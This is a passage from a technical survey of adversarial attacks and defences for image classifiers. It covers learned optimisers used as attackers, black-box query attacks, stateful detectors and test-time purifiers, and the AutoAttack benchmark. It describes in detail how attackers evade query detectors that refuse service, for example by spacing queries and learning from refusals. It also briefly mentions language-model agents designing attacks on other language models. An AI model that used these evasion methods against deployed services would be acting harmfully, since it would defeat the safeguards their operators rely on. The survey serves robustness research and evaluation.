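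The classifier trained with the first version had 0.01 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD. Those trained with the other two versions reached 51.17 and 54.32 per cent, compared with 47.04 per cent for PGD training. Jiang and colleagues took this baseline from Mądry and colleagues' paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gain. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, they trained the baseline themselves. It reached 23.75 per cent, compared with 28.67 and 31.03 per cent for the two learned versions. Training was also faster, because the learned attackers needed one or two gradients per image instead of ten. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took 617.5 seconds with the one-step gradient attacker and 1,310.8 seconds with PGD.

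Jiang and colleagues describe the two-step attacker as a recurrent network of length two. But like PGD, it passes only the altered image from one step to the next, so its advantage cannot come from a memory of earlier gradients.

Xiong and Hsieh used an attacker with a real hidden state. They first tested whether using a stronger attack during adversarial training would make the training more effective. On MNIST, they set PGD's step size by starting with a large step and halving it until the loss rose enough. This stronger attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary adversarially trained classifier from 87.33 to 86.09 per cent. A classifier trained against it kept 88.00 per cent. Trying several step sizes for every update was too slow for regular use, so they looked for a network that could produce good steps directly.

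The attacker is a simple recurrent network that keeps a hidden state of ten numbers for each pixel value. It has 120 weights: 10 for the incoming gradient, 100 for the previous hidden state and 10 for the output. It leaves out the usual constant terms because a constant would keep moving a pixel even after its gradient had fallen to zero at a maximum of the loss.

For each batch of images, the recurrent network runs a ten-step attack. Training then changes its weights $\phi$ to increase a weighted sum of the losses, and the classifier's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the final images:

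$$\max_\phi \sum_{t=1}^{10} t\,L(\theta, x_t, y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\theta\; L(\theta, x_{10}, y)$$

The tenth step counts ten times as much as the first, but the early steps still contribute, which rewards quick progress. The attacker keeps adapting as the classifier changes.

Xiong and Hsieh applied the method to standard adversarial training and to TRADES, a variant with separate penalties for errors on ordinary images and for differences between a classifier's outputs on an image and on its attacked version. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a VGG-16 classifier, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Each figure is the lowest from five training runs.

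| Training method | PGD, 10 steps | RNN, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini and Wagner, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.32 | 41.07 | 40.75 | 42.26 |
| Standard, with the RNN | 44.98 | 43.21 | 42.89 | 43.67 |
| TRADES | 48.83 | 48.38 | 48.30 | 45.94 |
| TRADES, with the RNN | 50.23 | 49.49 | 49.42 | 47.23 |

Against the strongest attack in each row, the recurrent network raised robust accuracy from 40.75 to 42.89 per cent for standard training and from 45.94 to 47.23 per cent for TRADES. With a larger classifier, the gains were 0.85 and 1.43 percentage points. Adversarial examples computed on another adversarially trained network were much weaker than these white-box attacks, so this test showed no sign of obfuscated gradients.

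The recurrent network also did far better than an earlier learned attacker, a convolutional network with 500,944 weights. Training with that attacker took about seven times as long and produced a classifier with a robust accuracy of 34.27 per cent.

These results show that a learned attacker can improve adversarial training, but not that its memory caused the improvement. All the methods used ten attack steps, and the recurrent network roughly doubled the training time. A defender could have used that time to run about twenty steps of PGD. Xiong and Hsieh's experiment with step sizes had also produced a more robust classifier without learned memory.

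### The same network as an attacker

The table also shows how the recurrent network performed as a test of other defences. Although it was trained alongside a different classifier, it did more damage in ten steps than PGD did in ten. Its main advantage was speed. Against standard adversarial training, its ten steps nearly matched 100 steps of PGD, and when Xiong and Hsieh ran it for 40 steps, it reduced accuracy to 40.70 per cent, just below PGD's 40.75.

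Against TRADES, the 100-step Carlini and Wagner attack was clearly stronger than the recurrent network. It left 45.94 per cent accuracy, compared with 48.38 per cent for the network after ten steps and 48.27 after 40. Running PGD for 100 steps left 48.30 per cent, so the number of steps doesn't explain the difference. The recurrent network probably did worse, despite its better update rule, because its objective was less suitable. It had learned to raise the loss used in training, while the Carlini and Wagner attack compares logits directly.

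Xiong and Hsieh also recorded how the classifier's loss rose during each attack. The recurrent network's lead over the other attacks was clearest in the first few steps, when its hidden state contained little history. This suggests that much of its advantage came from well-chosen early steps. But the evidence is weak, because later steps have less room to raise the loss once many pixels have changed as much as the budget allows.

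### Training an attacker on several defences

A tester would prefer an optimiser that works on new defences without retraining. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, tried to build one with a two-layer LSTM, again using shared weights and a separate hidden state for each pixel value. Its output $s_t$ lies between −1 and 1, and the attack multiplies it by a step size $\alpha$. They trained it to maximise

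$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(L(\theta, x_t, y) - \lambda\,\big\|s_t - \mathrm{sign}(g_t)\big\|_2^2\Big)\Big]$$

where the average runs over images and defended classifiers. The first term rewards a high loss throughout the attack. The second, with $\lambda = 0.1$, penalises the LSTM for departing from PGD's direction. If PGD would move a pixel by $+1$ and the LSTM proposes 0.4, the penalty for that pixel is 0.1 × 0.6², or 0.036. The LSTM thus has to gain enough loss to justify the departure. With this penalty, training converged faster and produced a stronger attack than without it.

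The budget made the LSTM harder to train. When a step takes a pixel beyond the limit, the projection moves it back to the limit, and a slightly different step would end at the same place. The derivative is then zero, so the LSTM learns nothing from that pixel. Yang and colleagues therefore ignored the projection when calculating derivatives, as earlier attackers had ignored rounding.

To make the LSTM useful on unfamiliar defences, they trained it on four defended classifiers and simulated a change of target in every round. They chose three of the four at random, computed a trial update of the LSTM's weights on those, and checked whether the update also helped against the fourth:

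$$\phi' = \phi + \beta\,\nabla_\phi J_{\text{three}}(\phi), \qquad \max_\phi\; J_{\text{three}}(\phi) + \mu\,J_{\text{fourth}}(\phi')$$

With $\mu = 1$, success on the fourth classifier counts as much as success on the other three. An update that exploits a peculiarity of the three classifiers therefore scores poorly if it weakens the attack on the fourth.

Yang and colleagues call this attack MAMA. They also trained a separate LSTM for each defence, without the simulated change of target, and called that version BMA. Under the definitions used for hand-written attacks, BMA adapts its update rule to the defence, but MAMA is a fixed attack when used on a defence it was not trained against. For both attacks, people still chose the loss and how to compute the gradient.

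### The LSTM and the starting points

The main test covered twelve adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. MAMA reduced each one's accuracy by 0.03 to 0.40 percentage points more than AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. It needed about 2,000 forward passes per image, compared with about 7,400 for AutoAttack. MAMA had been trained on four of the twelve classifiers, but it did about as well on the other eight.

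But MAMA also chose its starting points with *output diversified initialisation*, a method from another group. PGD's random starting points may have little effect on the classifier's output, so this method first takes a few steps that raise a randomly weighted sum of the logits. If the weights are −0.8 for "cat", 0.6 for "dog" and −0.1 for "deer", these steps push a picture of a cat towards "dog". Another draw may push it towards "deer". The main search then starts from images that already produce different outputs.

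The table shows each effect separately for five of the twelve defences. PGD used the Carlini and Wagner loss. Both PGD and the two versions with diversified starts ran for 100 steps from 20 starting points.

| Defence | PGD, random starts | Diversified starts alone | Diversified starts and the LSTM (MAMA) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP (used to train MAMA) | 60.50 | 60.10 | 59.98 | 60.04 |
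| TRADES (used to train MAMA) | 53.95 | 53.09 | 53.02 | 53.09 |
| Pre-Training | 56.36 | 54.96 | 54.81 | 54.94 |
| LS | 54.44 | 52.72 | 52.60 | 53.00 |
| FastAT | 45.88 | 43.50 | 43.32 | 43.41 |

Across all twelve, the diversified starts alone reduced accuracy by 0.40 to 2.38 percentage points, or 1.33 on average. Adding the LSTM reduced it by a further 0.05 to 0.18 points, or 0.12 on average. On the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, these averages amount to about 133 more misclassified images from the diversified starts and about 12 more from the LSTM.

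The saving in computation also came mainly from the starting points. Even without the LSTM, the attack used only 2,000 forward passes. This version beat AutoAttack on two defences, tied on two and came within 0.12 points on the other eight. MAMA's largest lead over AutoAttack was 0.40 points, of which the diversified starts accounted for 0.28.

The LSTM's contribution was small but consistent. In a simpler test with 20 steps and the same Carlini and Wagner loss, BMA lowered the accuracy of four defences by 0.14 to 0.16 points more than PGD did. Yang and colleagues trained it four times, and the results for each defence differed by no more than 0.02 points. Combining it with a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size lowered accuracy by 0.15 to 0.49 points more than that version alone over 20 steps, and by 0.10 to 0.33 points more over 100. A badly chosen overall step size therefore can't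 fully explain the gain.

Hand-written memory did not help in the simpler test. Ordinary momentum left accuracy 0.35 to 0.64 points higher than PGD did, so it weakened the attack. Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients, was about as strong as PGD. If memory explains the LSTM's gain, it helped because the LSTM learned how to use it.

Yang and colleagues also gave the gradients to a convolutional network without memory, and its attack was 0.63 to 0.89 points weaker than PGD. This favours the LSTM, but the two networks differed in more than memory, since the convolutional network also combined information from neighbouring pixels and had a quite different structure. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Xiong and Hsieh report testing their recurrent network with its hidden state reset at every step.

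### Whether the update rule needed to adapt

Training on the defence under attack made almost no difference in the main test, where BMA and MAMA differed by at most 0.03 points on any of the twelve defences. MAMA also worked on other image collections without retraining, and was between 0 and 0.05 points stronger than AutoAttack on three CIFAR-100 and two ImageNet defences.

In a shorter, 20-step attack, the choice of training defences mattered more. PGD reduced accuracy on the Pre-Training defence to 56.77 per cent, and an LSTM trained on that defence reduced it to 56.63. MAMA, trained on four other defences, reduced it to 56.74 or 56.75, depending on which four. On FastAT, the figures were 46.69 for PGD, 46.54 for the specialised LSTM and 46.68 or 46.69 for MAMA. Moving to an unfamiliar defence removed most of the LSTM's already small gain over PGD. LSTMs trained on other defences without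 the simulated change of target were slightly weaker than PGD.

All twelve classifiers in the main test had informative gradients, and existing attacks were already similar in strength, so there may have been little left for any update rule to find. This fits the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues that gradient attacks will not do much better than PGD on such networks, as long as testers choose good starting points and a good loss. The results do not show how a learned optimiser would perform on a defence such as k-winners-take-all, whose gradients point in unhelpful directions. An LSTM that receives only bad gradients might learn to average them or might have nothing useful to learn from.

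### Black-box attacks and noisy gradients

Memory has more to contribute when each gradient is noisy. A black-box attacker who sees the classifier's scores can estimate a gradient by making small random changes to the image:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{\mu q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\big[F(x+\mu u_i) - F(x)\big]\,u_i$$

Here $F$ is the attack's objective, each $u_i$ is a random direction, and $\mu$ is a small distance. A direction in which the objective rises sharply gets a large weight in the sum. Each direction requires one query, and the unchanged image requires one more.

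*Learning to Learn by Zeroth-Order Oracle* (Ruan, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) used 20 directions per step for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10, or 21 and 51 queries per step. An attack of 200 steps, the length of the paper's training runs, would make about 4,200 queries per MNIST image and 10,200 per CIFAR-10 image.

Even so, a single estimate is poor, because 20 directions cover only a small part of the possible changes to an MNIST image's 784 pixel values. For $d$ pixel values and $q$ random directions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about $\sqrt{q/(q+d)}$. A perfect match would give 1, but the value is 0.16 for MNIST and 0.13 for CIFAR-10. The errors at successive steps are largely independent, so a hidden state can cancel some of them by combining several estimates.

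Ruan and colleagues trained two small LSTMs, each with ten hidden units. One turns the estimated gradient into a step. The other uses the last estimate and the last step to decide how strongly to vary each pixel in the next set of queries. If the attack has mostly been changing the pixels around a digit's upper stroke, for example, the second LSTM concentrates the queries there. The attack might then never explore the rest of the image, so at each step it chooses at random between the learned directions and ordinary ones, with equal probability.

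The LSTMs were trained on 100 images from each collection and tested on another 100, using classifiers with no stated defence. The learned attack reduced its objective faster and further than three tuned hand-written optimisers that made the same number of queries per step. On one MNIST image, its steps were visibly smoother than the estimated gradients that produced them.

Further tests give better evidence for learned memory than the white-box studies do. Removing either LSTM made the attack slower or its final result worse. Ruan and colleagues also replaced the second LSTM with a hand-written method that steered the queries using the same two inputs, the last estimate and the last step. This method helped much less than the LSTM on MNIST and had a negligible effect on CIFAR-10. The benefit therefore depended on how the attack used its past results, as well as on having them. However, they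 did not compare the LSTMs with versions whose hidden states were reset, and a learned network without memory might have produced some of the gain.

Training such an attack takes many queries for someone with only black-box access, because the LSTMs learn from gradients of the attack's objective. Ruan and colleagues suggest either assuming access to these gradients during training or estimating them one pixel value at a time. Estimation takes two queries per value, or 1,568 for a single MNIST gradient and 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 gradient. This is worthwhile only if the attacker can reuse the optimiser on many images. Reuse across tasks seems possible, since an optimiser trained on MNIST and then adjusted on CIFAR-10 did about as well as one trained on CIFAR-10 from the start.

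### Learned optimisers since 2022

A short search of the literature since 2022 found no recurrent attack with a clearly larger advantage over standard attacks on defended classifiers. *M-L2O* (2023), a study of learned optimisers in general, still cites Jiang and colleagues and Xiong and Hsieh as its examples from adversarial training, and calls poor generalisation the "curse" of learned optimisers. Research on the per-parameter LSTM has continued outside security, for instance in *Enhancing Fractional Gradient Descent with Learned Optimizers* (2025). *L2O-CCG* (2026) uses a learned optimiser to find worst-case scenarios for planning under uncertainty, but still restarts it from many random points and keeps the best result.

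Newer work on attacks mostly automates other decisions. *Efficient Non-Parametric Optimizer Search for Diverse Tasks* (2022) describes a search for update rules that have no learned weights, with the self-adjusting version of PGD as the baseline. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how to choose a set of attacks to run together. In *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design* (2022), an evolutionary search found an attack that left one CIFAR-10 defence with 1.88 per cent accuracy, compared with 3.0 per cent for the better of two attacks from an earlier automated search. *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023) continues the effort to reuse experience across black-box targets, but trains a generator of adversarial changes instead of a recurrent update rule.

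Language models have since made it possible to automate more of the design. In *Claudini* (2026), language-model agents wrote and tested complete algorithms for attacking other language models, and the best algorithm outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

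## From 2019: defences that react to the attacker

Most of the defences described so far do not change after training, and the attacker can search for as long as he likes. A company that runs a model as an online service receives every query, so it might respond during the attack and regain the advantage of moving last. *Stateful detectors* store past queries and refuse service when a sequence of them looks like an attack. *Test-time defences* alter each input, or the model itself, before classifying.

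### Detecting near-duplicate queries

A black-box attacker who estimates gradients has to send dozens of slightly different versions of an image for each step. Honest users rarely do this. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector on this difference. It keeps a history of queries for each account and compares every new query with it. Comparing pixels would be easy to evade, because a small shift or rotation changes a great many of them. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a network $E$ to reduce each image to a *fingerprint* of 256 numbers, by minimising

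$$\|E(x)-E(x^+)\|_2^2 + \max\big(0,\; m^2-\|E(x')-E(x^-)\|_2^2\big)$$

Here $x^+$ is a rotated, brightened or otherwise altered copy of $x$, and $x'$ and $x^-$ are two different images. The first term pulls the fingerprints of copies together, and the second pushes those of different images at least $m$ apart.

The detector flags a query if its fingerprint is too close, on average, to the 50 nearest fingerprints $e_1, \dots, e_{50}$ in the account's history:

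$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\|E(x)-e_i\|_2 < \tau$$

A higher threshold $\tau$ catches more attacks but also flags more honest users. Chen and colleagues set it so that 0.1 per cent of the training images would cause a false alarm if someone sent them in random order. After an alarm, the service closes the account and clears its history, so the number of alarms is the number of accounts an attacker needs.

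Two standard attacks still succeeded every time on CIFAR-10, but the detector flagged them repeatedly. NES, which estimates gradients, needed 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 alarms. The Boundary Attack, which starts from an image of the desired class and follows the class boundary towards the original, needed 14,720 queries and set off 288 alarms. Each alarm requires 50 earlier queries, so the detector can raise at most one per 51 queries, and both attacks triggered almost that many.

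Chen and colleagues then tried adaptive attacks called *query blinding*. The attacker alters every image before sending it, for instance by changing the brightness, and hopes that the detector will miss the resemblance between images while the classifier still gives the same label. In the strongest version, a trained network chose the alterations. It succeeded in 76 per cent of attempts and set off 97 alarms on average, compared with 12 when the detector matched images by their pixels.

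### A shared store of hashes

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, objected that attackers can easily open many accounts. Because the earlier detector clears its history after each alarm, it flags fewer than 2 per cent of attack queries. Attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded 78 to 100 per cent of the time. Blacklight keeps a single history for all accounts and refuses every query it flags.

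Blacklight makes its fingerprints from hashes so that it can search such a large store quickly. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, writes them out in one row, and slides a window of 20 values along the row. A hash function converts each window into a large number, and any change in the window produces an unrelated number. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 windows. Blacklight sorts the hashes numerically, keeps the top 50, and flags a query if it shares more than 25 of them with any stored query. Changing one pixel value enough to alter its rounded value affects at most 20 windows, less than 1 per cent of the total, so nearly all of the 50 hashes usually stay the same. The defender also mixes a secret random value, the *salt*, into the hash function, which prevents attackers from computing fingerprints themselves.

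Li and colleagues tested five attacks on four image collections. Blacklight detected every attack, usually within seven queries. When Blacklight refused the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. False alarms stayed below 0.1 per cent. Blacklight empties its store periodically, but an attacker who waited for a daily reset after each refusal would have needed about three years with the fastest attack. Li and colleagues also altered the attacks with noise, rotations and larger steps, and Blacklight detected all those that still worked. In these tests a single alarm counted as detection, which is much weaker than stopping the attack.

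### Learning from refusals

An attacker learns from each refusal that a query was too similar to an earlier one. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, built an attack that uses this information. It first estimates from the detector's responses how different queries must be to be accepted. It then runs an ordinary black-box attack with queries spaced roughly as closely as the detector allows, and replaces any that are still refused. Close spacing matters because widely separated queries give poor gradient estimates. Query blinding had this problem, since its random alterations often disrupted the search.

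Feng and colleagues added the adjustment to six attacks. The table shows success rates in per cent on 100 CIFAR-10 images against Blacklight and PIHA, another hash-based detector.

| Attack | Blacklight, unchanged attack | Blacklight, refused queries replaced | Blacklight, spacing also adjusted | PIHA, unchanged attack | PIHA, spacing also adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0 | 0 | 99 | 0 | 83 |
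| Square | 0 | 0 | 93 | 29 | 99 |
| HSJA | 0 | 0 | 82 | 0 | 76 |
| QEBA | 0 | 0 | 98 | 0 | 95 |
| SurFree | 0 | 79 | 81 | 0 | 67 |
| Boundary | 0 | 7 | 98 | 0 | 90 |

The unchanged attacks stopped at the first refusal, so persistence alone explains part of the difference. It explains nearly all of the difference for SurFree, which does not estimate gradients. NES, HSJA and QEBA, which do estimate gradients, made no progress against Blacklight until the attacker also adjusted the spacing. Results against Blacklight varied more on ImageNet, where the adjusted NES succeeded every time, but HSJA and QEBA succeeded on half the images and the Boundary Attack on 38 per cent.

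The attack uses the same settings against every detector and finds the right spacing by itself. For this attack, a person only had to notice once that refusals leak information, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had argued that people must design adaptive attacks by hand.

Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by raising its similarity threshold, which increased false alarms from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of honest queries. The attack then spaced its queries further apart, and all six versions still succeeded more than 63 per cent of the time. With Blacklight and PIHA running together, success rates were 63 to 95 per cent.

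Newer detectors use more of the available evidence. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes a detector that examines the whole history of queries, because comparing single pairs of queries is easy to evade. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) also uses patterns in the classifier's successive answers. In the tests for *AdvQDet* (2024), a detector caught all six adjusted attacks within three queries on average and reduced their success rate to zero. However, its designers ran those tests themselves, and Blacklight's designers had also reported a success rate of zero.

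### Changing the input or the model

Test-time defences usually respond to one image at a time and don't need a history of earlier ones. An *input purifier* alters the image before the classifier receives it, while *model adaptation* changes the classifier's parameters or internal values to suit the image. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine such defences, assuming an attacker who knows everything about the defence except its random numbers.

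The table compares each defence with its *base model*, the same classifier without the reaction. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent on CIFAR-10, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ unless the table gives another value. The last column shows how many times longer the defended model takes to classify an image.

| Reaction | Reported | Re-tested | Base model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner layer that settles into a stable state | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
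| Correcting the inner layers, $\varepsilon = 2/255$ | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Altering the image to raise the loss summed over all labels | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Raising confidence in the first guess | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Making altered copies of the image agree | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| One-step purifier with an extra network | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Altering the image until a detector accepts it | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
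| Restoring natural image structure | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Adding noise and removing it | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

All nine defences did worse than their designers had reported. Four made a robust base model weaker, but three of those losses were 2 points or less, so it is safer to conclude that reacting to the attacker added nothing. Another four improved on base models that had little or no robustness. The best of these reached 33.7 per cent, below the 47 per cent that Athalye and colleagues had measured for ordinary adversarial training with almost the same budget.

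The defence that raises confidence in the first guess can look effective without making the model more robust. It alters the image to make the base model's label more certain. This almost never changes the label, so an image that fools the base model also fools the defended one. But the classifier becomes confident nearly everywhere, which flattens the loss and hinders attacks that rely on gradients or scores. Under RayS, an attack that uses only the final label, accuracy was 66.6 per cent with or without the defence.

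Some of the original tests also contained a simple mistake. The designers ran AutoAttack on the base model and replayed its results on the defended one. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so against a robust base model most of the images they replayed were unaltered. For the defence with the stable layer, this procedure gave 60.9 per cent. Croce and colleagues instead replayed altered images, including those that had failed to fool the base model, and measured 52.2 per cent without needing to adapt the attack to the added layer.

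### Adding noise and removing it

A *diffusion model* generates images by removing noise step by step. A purifier based on one adds random noise to the input and has the model remove it, in the hope that the attacker's changes disappear along with the noise. The last defence in the table is an early relative of these purifiers and computes

$$x_0 = x+\xi, \qquad x_i = x_{i-1} + \alpha_i\, s(x_{i-1})$$

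Here $\xi$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, $\alpha_i$ is a step size, and $s$ is a network that estimates how to make an image more natural. The defence takes ten steps, repeats the process with ten different draws of noise, and averages the classifier's probabilities.

The noise is typically eight times as large as the attacker's budget of 0.031. Croce and colleagues still reduced robust accuracy from the reported 69.71 per cent to 33.7 by using expectation over transformation, averaging gradients over 200 random draws at every step. The designers had averaged too, but they had computed gradients as if purification did nothing. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this shortcut works for blurring or JPEG compression, which leave an image almost unchanged. It works much less well for diffusion, which considerably changes even clean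 images.

Later work re-tested DiffPure, a diffusion purifier from 2022, and its successors. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that PGD with averaged gradients lowered the accuracy of DiffPure and a similar defence more than AutoAttack did. In *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024), purification did better than adversarial training under AutoAttack but worse under PGD with averaging. *ADBM* (2024) still describes the adaptive tests of DiffPure as insufficient and repeats them with exact gradients and many more steps and random draws. *NADD* (2026) warns that the adjoint method, which computes approximate gradients with little memory, can overstate robust accuracy.

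Exact gradients take a lot of computing resources because the attacker has to differentiate through every denoising step. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) still names memory and randomness as the main obstacles to reliable tests. In *Keep It Real* (2025), 100 steps of PGD reduced the estimated worst-case accuracy of a weakened purifier with nine denoising steps to 14.1 per cent. Part of that loss may come from the purifier itself, because its output varies and sometimes causes the classifier to mislabel images it otherwise labels correctly.

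*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes the remaining robustness mostly to randomness. When the attacker knew the random draws in its tests, the purifiers largely failed to remove adversarial changes. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise describes purification as smoothing these changes more often than reversing them. Designers can't simply add more noise, because the experiments in *DiffAttack* (2023) show that longer diffusion lowers accuracy on clean images. They also show that shorter diffusion makes the gradients easier to compute.

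An attacker can also choose changes that denoising tends to preserve. DiffBreak, a 2025 attack by Kassis and colleagues, makes smooth changes across larger areas of the image. In the tests for *TARO* (2026), DiffBreak reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0 per cent, though TARO's own purifier remained much more accurate. DiffBreak limits perceived difference rather than the change to each pixel, so these results do not refute claims about a fixed $\varepsilon$.

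### Why reacting is not moving last

A purifier reacts after the attacker has sent an image, but its designer chose the rule for that reaction beforehand. If $r$ is the rule and $\omega$ stands for any random draws, an attacker who knows the rule solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_\omega\Big[L\big(\theta,\, r(x+\delta,\omega),\, y\big)\Big]$$

This is the original attacker's problem with a more complicated classifier. Even if $r$ runs hundreds of optimisation steps, it is still a function of the image, so the attacker can search for an image that produces a bad result after the reaction. The defender has therefore committed first, as in the Stackelberg game.

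The same applies to a stateful detector, except that its answer to a query also depends on all earlier queries. The attacker therefore has to choose a sequence of queries, using each answer to plan the next. Feng and colleagues' adjustment is a simple strategy of this kind. To regain the last move, a defender would have to respond in a way that the attacker cannot predict or discover in time.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) measured how much attackers gain from knowing the defence, using 60 pages of the kind that AI agents process as images. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0 per cent against attackers who did not know about the defence and 8.3 per cent against those who did. With added noise, it was 39.6 and 12.1 per cent. The informed attackers made several attempts on each page and needed only one success, which may account for some of the difference.

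### What still raises the attacker's cost

Keeping part of a defence secret helps only if the attacker needs to know that part. Blacklight's secret salt prevents attackers from calculating fingerprints, but Feng and colleagues needed only to know whether the detector had accepted a query. Chen and colleagues kept their encoder secret and estimated that an attacker could learn about 5.6 bits of information about it from each closed account, so reconstructing it would take thousands of accounts. Delaying closure until an account's query count reaches the next power of two limits the leak to about 4.4 bits for accounts with up to a million queries, but may halve the number of accounts that a direct attack needs.

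Randomness in a purifier multiplies the attacker's computation by forcing them to average over many draws. Random answers from a detector are riskier because, as Feng and colleagues point out, if a service returned a random label whenever it detected a repeated query, anyone could get an image mislabelled by sending it twice.

The cost of queries depends heavily on the attacks available at the time. Chen and colleagues considered an attacker with one account who knows when an alarm is about to occur and waits for the history to expire. If the service kept queries for 100 hours, 97 alarms would delay the attacker by more than a year. If it kept the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker could replace them with new ones, for a total of about $1,500 per adversarial image, compared with $20 without the detector. Four years later, Feng and colleagues evaded the same detector with unmodified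 attacks spread over several accounts. SurFree, which accepts any wrong label, needed three accounts, and attacks aimed at a particular label needed 18 to 21. NES needed about 1,540 queries against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, up from 900, which added less than a dollar. The largest increase they found was about $18, for an attack on ImageNet that aimed at a chosen label and received only labels.

Such costs may deter an attacker who needs thousands of adversarial images but matter little to one who needs a single image. Query limits also don't affect an attacker who computes an adversarial image on another model and sends it once. Chen and colleagues therefore suggested combining their detector with ensemble adversarial training, which makes these transferred images less effective.

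Heavy computation can hinder testers more than attackers. The attack on the diffusion purifier in *Keep It Real* processed 16 images a day on one A100 data-centre processor. At that rate, testing the 512 images used for *ADBM* would take 32 days, while an attacker could process one image in an hour and a half.

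## From 2020: standard attack suites and the defences that kept part of their accuracy

A robust accuracy published before 2020 depended partly on how hard the defence's designers had tried to lower it. The ensemble trained for diversity had scored 48 per cent after ten attack steps and 10 per cent after 250. A tester had to attack two defences again to compare them fairly. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack, a test that leaves the tester almost nothing to choose.

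### Four attacks with fixed settings

AutoAttack begins with two improved versions of PGD. Croce and Hein traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the usual training loss, *cross-entropy*, and replaced both.

Their *Auto-PGD* starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$, large enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. A run of 100 steps has checkpoints after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than 75 per cent of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, Auto-PGD halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. It does the same if the step size was left unchanged at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. It also adds part of the previous move to each new one, which gives it a simple memory that follows a hand-written rule.

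The new loss is the *difference of logits ratio*:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 10, 7 and 4 and the first label is correct, the loss is −3/6, or −0.5. The loss is positive only when a wrong label has the largest logit. Multiplying all the logits by 100, as defensive distillation in effect did, leaves the loss at −0.5, but the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero.

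Croce and Hein measured both changes on 43 defended classifiers. The best ordinary version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84 per cent with the cross-entropy loss and 50.47 per cent with the new loss. Auto-PGD with the new loss left 48.53 per cent. Changing the loss therefore lowered accuracy more than changing the step size. The older Carlini and Wagner loss did almost as well as the new one on average, but was up to 21 per cent worse on individual classifiers.

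The complete suite consists of:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy;
- Auto-PGD with a version of the new loss that aims at nine wrong labels in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label;
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes 5,000 queries and can succeed where gradients mislead the others.

The first three run for 100 steps per attempt. Each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones.

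AutoAttack uses the same settings for every defence, so a difference between two scores no longer reflects how hard each tester tried. Each score is still only an upper bound on the defence's accuracy under attack, and the bound may be looser for some defences than for others. AutoAttack adjusts its step size during a run, but it is not tailored to each defence.

AutoAttack was still stronger than most designers' own tests. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they found a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 classifiers the reduction was more than 10 per cent. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but did not claim that it was the strongest possible one.

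### What RobustBench counts

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, and ran AutoAttack themselves on the submitted models so that the same test could be used to rank them. For each model, RobustBench lists the accuracy on ordinary images, the accuracy under AutoAttack, and the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. Attacks may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The leaderboard also shows whether the designers trained on extra data, which gives a clear advantage.

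The leaderboard excludes three kinds of defence:

- classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, such as those that round their inputs;
- classifiers that make random choices;
- classifiers that run an optimisation loop for every image.

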